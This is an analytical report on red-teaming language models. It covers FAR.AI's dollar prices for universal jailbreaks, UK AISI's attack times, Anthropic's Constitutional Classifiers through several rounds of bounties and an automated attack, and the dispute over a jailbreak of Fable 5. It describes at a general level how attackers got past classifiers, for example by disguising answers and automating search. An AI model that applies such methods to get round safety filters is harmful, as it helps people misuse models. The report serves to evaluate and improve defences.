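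These results are strong evidence that testing with familiar attacks is misleading, but weaker evidence that outsiders are needed to find the failures it misses. Several of the attackers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they added patience and attention to how each defence worked, which a defender could supply too. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to attack their own defences by hand, because the person who designed a defence is often in the best position to find its weaknesses.

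The results also don't show how much work it would take to break a defence. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know only whether each defence could be broken. They mostly tested the defences one at a time, although they report that combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

### New kinds of failure, or more of the known ones

If outsiders mainly find more examples of known failures, a developer could in principle find them too with more staff and computing power. But more of the same internal testing won't help if outsiders find kinds of failure that experts had never considered.

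Most of the evidence suggests that outsiders find more examples of known kinds of failure. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in their contest into 27 strategies according to the idea behind them. Two of the three most successful strategies were forms of social engineering that researchers had described long before. The number 27 is only a rough guide, because language models did most of the sorting, and almost any attack will look familiar if the categories are broad enough.

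FAR.AI's leaderboard test also supports this, since some of the jailbreaks that worked came from public material. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* places every weakness FAR.AI found in a known class, but the test used software that recombines known techniques, so it was unlikely to find a new class. The result shows that old attacks still work on some models, but it doesn't show how many new ones exist. Davies gives a similar example from UK AISI, where the model his team broke in ten minutes was vulnerable to a public attack the team already knew.

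Independent rediscovery would be another clue. When several people arrive separately at the same attack, a competent internal team would probably have arrived at it too. When an attack comes from only one person out of hundreds, a team without that person could easily miss it. (Statisticians can also use such overlaps to estimate how many failures nobody has found.)

The little evidence there is comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios and found five. Four of the groups came from one participant each, including the largest, a template that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The fifth came from nine participants.

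At face value this favours the outsiders' view, since the most widely effective attack in the contest might never have appeared if one person had not taken part. The method probably understates rediscovery, though. It grouped attacks by similar wording, so two people who had the same idea but expressed it differently would have been put in separate groups. The nine people in the fifth group, however, may not have worked independently, because they could all have learned the technique from the same public source. Settling the question would require comparing the contest's attacks with each developer's private list of known attacks.

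### From missed failures to the model's internals

Some people go further and conclude that no amount of testing can replace understanding what goes on inside a model. McGregor and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues whose title comes close to this view, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. But the title is about how much access auditors need, and it leaves room for testing by people with more.

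The researchers who ran the largest tests are more cautious. Nasr and colleagues want evaluations with stronger attackers, including people who know the details of every defence. Dziemian and colleagues call for systems that limit what an agent can do with untrusted material. They leave open whether monitoring a model's internal activity would catch attacks that aren't visible in its final answer.

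Attackers may not gain much from access to a model's internals. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks that calculate directly on a model's weights were less reliable than attacks that work only with text, and they generally recommend the latter. Bullwinkel (2024) reports similar lessons from Microsoft's red team in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, writing that breaking an AI system does not require that kind of calculation and that human testers remain crucial. These findings are about discovering attacks, and a defender might still need to look inside a model to know that none are left.

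A more basic objection is that many of the misses occurred because the developer knew of a defence and had not applied it, or had applied it badly. FAR.AI maintains that other companies' products already use defences against every weakness it found. On this account, the people who broke Grok 4.5 for $58 exposed a lack of investment, and SpaceXAI could have learned the same thing by copying its competitors. OLMo's filter had a similar problem at DEF CON. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted the model again with added instructions to refuse, instead of guaranteeing a refusal. The organisers discovered only during the event that this made jailbreaks easier. OpenAI also misconfigured its safeguards for GPT-5.5. These developers needed better engineering, and a theory of the model's internals would not have helped them much.

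The objection fits Grok 4.5 well but not GPT-5.6. UK AISI kept jailbreaking GPT-5.6 up to launch despite OpenAI's layered safeguards and huge automated search, which is hard to attribute to neglect. But UK AISI's testers were invited experts with grey-box access, so their success is a reason to bring in a second skilled team before launch, and it only indirectly supports the idea that a crowd would find what both teams missed.

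## The view that sustained search finds most failures that matter

People who trust sustained search accept that skilled attackers can break almost any model. They don't see this as strong evidence against their view, because developers never aimed to build an unbreakable model.

On this view, the aim is to make a jailbreak cost more than a likely attacker will pay. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* starts from the premise that every frontier model has a price to break, and is concerned with whether that price is high enough. An attacker who meets a refusal will probably try again, then try other models. The defense succeeds if they give up, or are noticed by the people monitoring for abuse, before they find a way in.

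Finding and fixing jailbreaks is supposed to make attacks more difficult, because when a developer blocks the easiest known jailbreak, the next attacker has to find a harder one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. FAR.AI tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. According to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, this testing contributed to fixes, and FAR.AI found GPT-5's safeguards against weapons requests stronger than those of the earlier o3.

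Making jailbreaks harder to find stops more attackers when failed attempts can get them banned. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% chance of a ban, and a banned attacker can't easily get another account. An attacker who fails ten times before succeeding has about a 90% chance of avoiding a ban until then (0.99¹⁰), while one who fails 300 times has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰). A repair that raises the number of failures from ten to 300 would therefore stop most of the people who would have used a jailbreak, even though one still exists.

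The argument therefore depends on how much jailbreaks cost and whether the cost is rising. There are only a few measurements.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known measurement is UK AISI's comparison of two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, roughly a fortyfold increase. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

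The two times measure different kinds of work, though. The testers broke the first system with a public attack but had to invent one for the second, and that difference may account for much of the fortyfold increase.

This is still progress, since many people can copy an attack from a forum and far fewer can devise their own. But a developer can make this gain only once, because after the public attacks stop working, further increases have to come from making new attacks harder to devise. The comparison is no reason to expect another fortyfold increase in the next six months.

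It also covers only two models, one domain and one team. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and his other figures vary widely depending on what was tested. His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test didn't check whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

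UK AISI credits the increase to companies' investment in their defences rather than to smarter models. Davies recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to understand their situation well enough to refuse. The institute's data give little support for this, since capability and resistance had only a weak positive correlation of about 0.31 (R² = 0.097). Those data come from a contest on AI agents, so they are only indirect evidence about biology jailbreaks.

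This is encouraging for the optimists because it suggests that developers can make models more resistant with classifiers, training and repair. It also means that a company that doesn't take these measures shouldn't expect its models to become resistant just because they improve in other ways.

### How FAR.AI calculated a price

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard measures cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen.

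Their headline price is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search found 63 on Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each, so the whole random search cost only about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

An average like this isn't quite what an attacker would pay. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which imagines someone testing one combination at a time. The attacker tries it on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. If it survives, the attacker tests it on about a hundred, and stops at the first combination that proves universal. The expected cost is roughly:

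price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

The calculation also discounts near-duplicates, so ten versions of one trick count for less than ten different tricks.

The estimated cost of the same jailbreaks can vary by a factor of about forty, depending on how cost is defined. For cybersecurity on Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24, the second method gives $206, and an attacker who skips the quick screen would pay $954. The ranking of the models stayed the same in every variation that Timm and colleagues tried, so the comparison between models is much more reliable than any particular dollar figure.

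The technical report gives $58 as the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates this result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. Neither the random search nor the expert's choices produced a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

The search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so their price of more than $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the share that works is probably below 3 in 1,000, because a share that high would produce no successes only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The rarer jailbreaks are, the more it costs to find one by random search, so this limit on their share also sets a minimum price, which Timm and colleagues put at $14,200 with 95% confidence.

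They give the same $14,200 for every model and domain in which they found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, so the number reflects how far they looked. The real price for Fable 5 could be $15,000 or $15 million, and the search was too small to show which.

The expert's results are better evidence about the two models with strong safeguards, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 500 combinations of known techniques the expert chose, 385 (77%) were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 2% to 46%. The expert's choices thus worked much more often than random ones on the models with weak safeguards, but still none were universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

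### What the price leaves out

All of these prices assume an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit, which is the main reason to doubt that they are a good guide to novel attacks. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, the kind that do best against strong defences. GPT-5.5 shows how much this can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it either, yet UK AISI had found one in six hours, before OpenAI updated the safeguards. The two results don't contradict each other, but a zero on the leaderboard doesn't mean that a skilled team would need months to find a jailbreak.

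FAR.AI says much the same, calling the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A model that fails is missing defences its competitors use, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks the test doesn't include.

Other omissions make the prices too low. The formula includes only what the developer charges for using the model, not the attacker's time, the work of building the toolkit or any accounts lost to bans. FAR.AI's first screen alone sent 60,000 harmful requests to each model (1,500 combinations on each of 40 requests). An ordinary customer who did that would give a company's monitoring system many chances to detect it. If the company has good account enforcement, detection may deter such an attacker more than a $14,200 bill would.

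The results have still persuaded some people who know the field well. Gleave, who has worked on attacks of this kind for a decade, was fairly pessimistic about defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They also found that time alone isn't enough to strengthen safeguards. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5, but the newer model was about as easy to break, or easier, in every other domain.

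### Old jailbreaks on new models

If developers fix the failures people find, old jailbreaks should stop working on new models. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tries its whole catalogue on each new release. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

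The trend fits the optimists' prediction, but it is minor evidence. Hall treats 11 as a minimum because Anthropic cut the testing short when it suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so we can't turn the counts into success rates. The company also sells a scanner that checks models against known jailbreaks, so it has a commercial reason to present such counts as important.

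The counts also measure something much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak. Opus 4.8 was vulnerable to 91 of 0DIN's jailbreaks, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. And the count of old jailbreaks could fall even if people were steadily finding new ones, since Anthropic can train its models against attacks already in circulation.

Gray Swan publishes newer figures, using attacks from its public competitions. In November 2026, it estimated that a single attempt at a chemical weapons request had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 on average for Gemini and 71 for GPT. Neither number is large in itself. Whether 71 attempts is a serious obstacle depends mostly on how many the developer notices and how many separate answers the attacker needs.

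### Attackers can choose another model

An attacker doesn't have to break the best-defended model. FAR.AI itself argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends heavily on the weakest frontier models that people can access.

A test of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 shows how weak a model's safeguards can be. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports on a short, reusable text that lets anyone who has it jailbreak the model with almost no effort. Four months earlier, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood 1,500 combinations of techniques.

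Repair may not be possible for Kimi either. When Moonshot announced the model in October, it said it planned to publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In *Security Stress Test*, an earlier test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FAR.AI points out that a developer cannot patch copies of an open-weight model after release. Once someone shares a working jailbreak, it works on those copies indefinitely. Search and repair can then improve only the next version.

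One reply is that a weaker model gives weaker help. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the earlier Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, according to an assessment published by NIST, the US standards agency. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Moonshot says it then reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro. If that worked, a jailbroken K3.1 Pro could be willing to help with a cyberattack without being much good at it.

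UK AISI uses this to make a more modest case for safeguards. It expects dangerous capabilities to become cheaper and eventually spread to poorly defended models. Strong safeguards on the most capable models delay this, which gives defenders time to prepare. Some people call this delay an adaptation buffer. In December 2025 the institute put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. That may be long enough to fix widely used software, but it seems short for preparing against a new biological threat.

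The reply also works better for Kimi than for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were flagship models from leading companies when FAR.AI jailbroke them for under $300. An attacker who chose one of those models may not have given up much capability. SpaceXAI and Google can at least repair their models, because the models run on the companies' own computers.

### Automation and the price of expertise

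Seven hours of expert work is an obstacle only while experts are scarce. If a program can do the same work, an attacker can run a hundred copies overnight, and the fortyfold increase may add only a modest computing bill. UK AISI has already automated an attack on Anthropic's classifiers. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress, and he thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated opponents.

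Developers can run the same programs before release, without the retail prices or risk of a ban that attackers face, and then fix what they find. Timm and colleagues expect that flaws a cheap automated search can find will also be easy to patch. If both sides had identical tools, a developer who searched first and harder would find most of what an attacker could.

So far, automated search has not replaced skilled people in testing the strongest safeguards. UK AISI's testers kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's huge automated search. Until automated search can find those jailbreaks too, developers who want to make jailbreaking harder for expert attackers will have to keep hiring experts of their own.

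## One defence through successive rounds of attack

Supporters of both views can cite the history of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's input and output filters. Since 2024, bounty hunters, the public, government testers and an automated program have attacked successive versions, and Anthropic has published detailed figures for much of this testing. This is the best documented case of a developer repeatedly testing and rebuilding one defence.

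The classifiers are named after a constitution, a written list of what they should block and what they should allow. The one for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model uses these rules to write sample requests and answers, and Anthropic adds translations, paraphrases and versions styled like known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains the classifiers to separate the harmful samples from the harmless ones. It says the output classifier reassesses the answer after every word or part of a word the model writes, so it can cut off an answer partway through.

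### The first bounty

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and counts 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. The 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so Anthropic usually says "over 3,000".

An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Participants filed 113 reports, of which none passed on all ten questions and nine passed on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. In many of the highest-scoring reports, participants had also exploited the automated grader with long or vaguely related answers that would have been of little use to someone building a weapon.

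But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have sold it as a product. The bounty therefore showed that a very strict filter could withstand a few thousand hours of attack, but not that a usable one could.

The count of zero also depends on Anthropic's decision to exclude one report, which appeared to succeed on all ten questions because a software error let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it. Anthropic reasoned that the classifier itself had worked. That distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker, and in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025), Anthropic wrote that it recognises jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. By that standard, the report excluded from the first bounty may have identified a legitimate vulnerability.

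Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a universal jailbreak, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Partial successes were common. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, but only four contained an answer to the hardest.

Anthropic worries less about partial success because building a weapon takes many steps. In its illustration, someone with an unguarded model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, while someone who does as well against the classifiers as the best participant has about a 77% chance. Over 50 steps, that difference cuts the chance of finishing by a factor of about 36,000 (0.95⁵⁰ ÷ 0.77⁵⁰). But the calculation treats the steps as independent, and Anthropic acknowledges that a real attacker could recover from a bad answer by asking again.

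Anthropic then built a more usable version, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The bounty participants never attacked this version, so the hours they spent on the earlier one are not evidence that this one is robust.

### The public challenge

The eight questions in the public demonstration of February 2025 were about chemical weapons. The usually quoted figures of 339 participants, more than 300,000 interactions and about 3,700 hours cover only those who got past the first question. Anthropic counted 13,960 users in total, who had more than 800,000 chats and spent over 10,000 hours.

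Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did in the last two days, but only one of them had a clearly universal jailbreak, and two had combined several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, the company that ran the bounty platform.

Holding out for five days was less impressive than it sounds. Anthropic estimates that each of the four successful entrants needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even 33 hours in five days is almost seven hours a day, so most people couldn't have finished sooner, even with steady progress. Anthropic also didn't announce the cash prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 until the third day.

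The hours entrants spent are better evidence of how hard the system was to break. After answering seven questions, every successful entrant still needed at least three hours for the last one. Their answers also lacked detail, and on seven of the eight questions, jailbroken answers that passed scored lower on average than the unguarded model's. Anthropic thinks the scores were lower largely because people moved on as soon as they passed, so the gap may overstate how much the jailbreaks damaged the answers.

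### Into service

Anthropic first deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, initially only against biological weapons, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). These classifiers were smaller than the ones in the public challenge, and Anthropic tuned them to refuse less. It warned that they might also be less robust. By then it had run another bounty, announced earlier that month in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), with rewards of up to $25,000. The bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had fixes for all of them.

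Anthropic expected more jailbreaks to follow. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the aim as limiting universal jailbreaks, finding those that appear and quickly fixing the weaknesses they exploit. The company forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly known on no more than 10 to 20% of days.

To test its repairs, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into two halves by date. It generated variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half and trained a classifier on them, which cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. This shows that a repair can stop new attacks, at least when they resemble the old ones, as these probably did because they came from the same programme. The repair also increased the share of questions that the classifier wrongly flagged in one set of advanced biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

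Government testers had more success than the bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) reports that they found several universal jailbreaks across different versions of the classifiers. Anthropic had given them internal documents, live classifier scores and unprotected models to practise on. It patched some of the weaknesses they found, but restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place.

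### The redesign of January 2026

The old design's output classifier checked the answer without the request, so an answer that looked harmless by itself could get through even if the request made its meaning obvious. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that checks the request and the answer together. It then adopted a two-stage check like OpenAI's to reduce computation. In the final version, the first stage uses the model's internal activity.

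Anthropic tested all four systems with bounty hunters. It classed a jailbreak as high-risk if the jailbreak produced answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Passed on all eight questions | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.073% |
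| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.050% |

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. The refusal rate comes from a month in which the classifiers ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with 23.7% for the version of early 2025.

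The zero for the two-stage version covers only the bounty. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic reports no such break of the final version, but doesn't say whether the same experts attacked it. Its public summary also makes the old design look better than the table does, because it mentions one universal jailbreak from the earlier bounty, while the paper reports four against the last-generation system.

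### The automated attack

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the method took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded with so little access. Anthropic has since developed mitigations aimed at this method.

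UK AISI contrasts its result with more than 3,700 hours of human attacks that produced a single full success. Those figures are correct for the public challenge, but bounty hunters and government testers had already broken other versions. UK AISI also doesn't say which generation of the classifiers it attacked, so its result may not apply to the final version.

### What search can take credit for

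The exchange classifier is the clearest example of a design that came from adversarial testing. Red-teamers exposed a blind spot in the old design, and Anthropic changed the design to remove it. These two systems also offer the cleanest comparison in the table, because Anthropic tested both under the same rules and built their main classifiers from the same model. Red-teamers made about half as many high-risk finds per attempt against the new system.

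Red-teaming contributed less to making the classifiers usable. Refusals fell from 44% of traffic to less than 0.1% mainly because Anthropic adjusted the thresholds, described harmless topics more fully and improved the training data. Much of the saving in computing came from newer models and better engineering. Red-teamers checked that the versions that were less strict and needed less computing could still resist attack.

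The lower rate of discovered jailbreaks against the last two systems is harder to interpret because Anthropic changed the bounty as well as the defence. It raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old questions with their scoring criteria. These changes, except perhaps the new questions, should have helped the attackers, which makes the low rate more impressive. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, so people had less reason to report one that worked on six of the eight. The model behind the classifiers also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic argues that this matters much less than the classifiers do.

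The final version also faced the fewest attempts, at 198,000. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would have produced only about one universal jailbreak, so finding none is weak evidence that the final version is stronger.

The time needed for a successful attack also did not rise steadily. It averaged 50 hours in the public challenge and 27 hours for the four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation system. The one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The only high-risk vulnerability found in the final version took 30 hours, though it wasn't universal. These figures leave out everyone who gave up, and the later attackers had more practice and help, so a stronger defence could still be broken in less time.

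### Where each view fits badly

The pessimists predict that someone will break each version, and that a clean result will last only until a better attacker arrives. Most of the sequence fits that prediction. The public challenge came weeks after the first bounty, outside experts broke the two-stage version that the bounty hunters had not, and UK AISI then automated the attack.

Their view is harder to reconcile with who succeeded. If dangerous failures were easy for a varied crowd to find, the 183 active participants in the first bounty should have done better, even against an overly strict filter. Later successes increasingly came from specialists who had inside information, exemption from bans or months to work. Almost all of them were also working with Anthropic or for its prizes, so Anthropic found these failures through its own search. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic still maintained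 in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its later model Claude Mythos.

The optimists predict that jailbreaks will become rarer and take more effort to find as the developer fixes the ones people report. The rate of high-risk discoveries did fall by almost three-quarters across the four systems, while the classifiers remained usable. The private jailbreaks don't contradict Anthropic's forecast, because it concerned jailbreaks that an ordinary attacker could look up.

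But repairing individual jailbreaks was not enough. Disguised answers were among the most successful approaches in February 2025, and the same broad weakness still let attackers through the last-generation system when Anthropic retested it for the 2026 paper. Anthropic needed a new design to deal with the weakness. UK AISI expects its automated method to be similarly hard to stop by improving the classifiers alone, because the method can generate new jailbreaks after a developer blocks the old ones. If so, the next gains will have to come from catching attackers through monitoring and bans, which the bounties did not test.

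## Whether the failures found are the ones that matter

Counting jailbreaks is of little use without knowing whether they could help anyone do harm. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government clashed over how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic, which considered it trivial, had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government responded to a report of the jailbreak with export controls that led the company to withdraw the model.

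Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic rated better at hacking than any other model it had evaluated. Anthropic gave only vetted organisations access to Mythos 5, and released Fable 5 to the public with stricter safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. The jailbreaks that matter most are therefore those that give ordinary users the abilities of Mythos 5.

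### Before the release

At launch, Anthropic announced that participants in an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, they spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. Only participants in a smaller, private contest attacked Fable 5 itself.

Most testers had to make the model carry out realistic attacks, such as writing ransomware or compromising a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that the safeguards would be the likely reason for a failed attempt.

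| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simpler task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| UK AISI | Fable 5, launch version | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then sometimes several steps of an agent task |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks (57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards) |
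| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8, Fable's safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers | About 20 hours on ransomware | No successes |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | Not stated | No tasks completed; uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, launch version | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful requests answered |

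Anthropic warns that participants in the contests could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. Real attackers could do both.

UK AISI's result is the most worrying for the defence because it concerns the system that Anthropic released. The unnamed partner's 30 public techniques all failed, but UK AISI's experts developed a working one within hours. They did not get the model to complete long tasks reliably. The institute called these results interim and cautioned against comparing Fable 5 with other models based on the time taken.

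Whether UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. FAR.AI tests only chat requests, and a technique that gets a model to answer single questions about several kinds of hacking might count as universal under its test. In its launch post, Anthropic said that nobody outside the company had found a universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks". Three days later, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) dropped that qualification and said that no tester had found one.

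Trajectory Labs' exploit also matters because a similar jailbreak of Fable 5 could be far more useful to an attacker. In Anthropic's Firefox test, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Anthropic doesn't report whether Trajectory's approach worked on Fable 5.

### From launch to withdrawal

Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after launch and posted screenshots as evidence. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The automatic switch to Opus 4.8 could explain the outputs that Anthropic said were not Fable 5's, although Anthropic did not offer that explanation. SecurityWeek reported no independent test of either account.

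Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials on 11 June and repeated it to the Treasury Secretary, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026).

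Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours early on Friday urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes and no details. That evening the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

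David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's side a day later. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass must be serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. Another official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. That is a reasonable ground for treating the same technique as more dangerous on Fable 5, provided the technique unlocks Mythos's capabilities.

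Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta, thought the government had overreacted. She had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic shared with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Danny Jenkins, who heads ThreatLocker, another security company, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. His demonstration supports Anthropic's point that weaker models already give this sort of help, but it also suggests that such help can be dangerous even when widely available.

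The order is poor evidence of how bad the jailbreak was, because officials had other worries. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes one of them. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### What Amazon's researchers had exposed

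Anthropic later checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Fable 5's outputs therefore gave an attacker very little new.

Weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's examples, but the same technique might have led Fable 5 to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. To rule this out, someone would have to try the technique on software that contains such flaws. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the only test it describes is the comparison with weaker models on Amazon's examples.

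Anthropic's position on the exploit code also seems inconsistent. It called the reported behaviour a borderline case, among the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. But when it later listed what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, it put exploit development among the high-risk uses. Anthropic may not have meant to include a demonstration that any current model can write. If so, it was judging the output by how much it helped an attacker, while its list sorts requests mainly by the kind of task.

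Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Officials had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible.

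### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

At the end of June, Anthropic graded every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as "minor" rather than "narrow harmful" or "universal", meaning it thought none had reached the behaviour it most wants to prevent. This grading is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's account of malicious answers about exploitation and several steps of malicious agent work, unless those outputs were also of little practical help.

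Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks is more detailed. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

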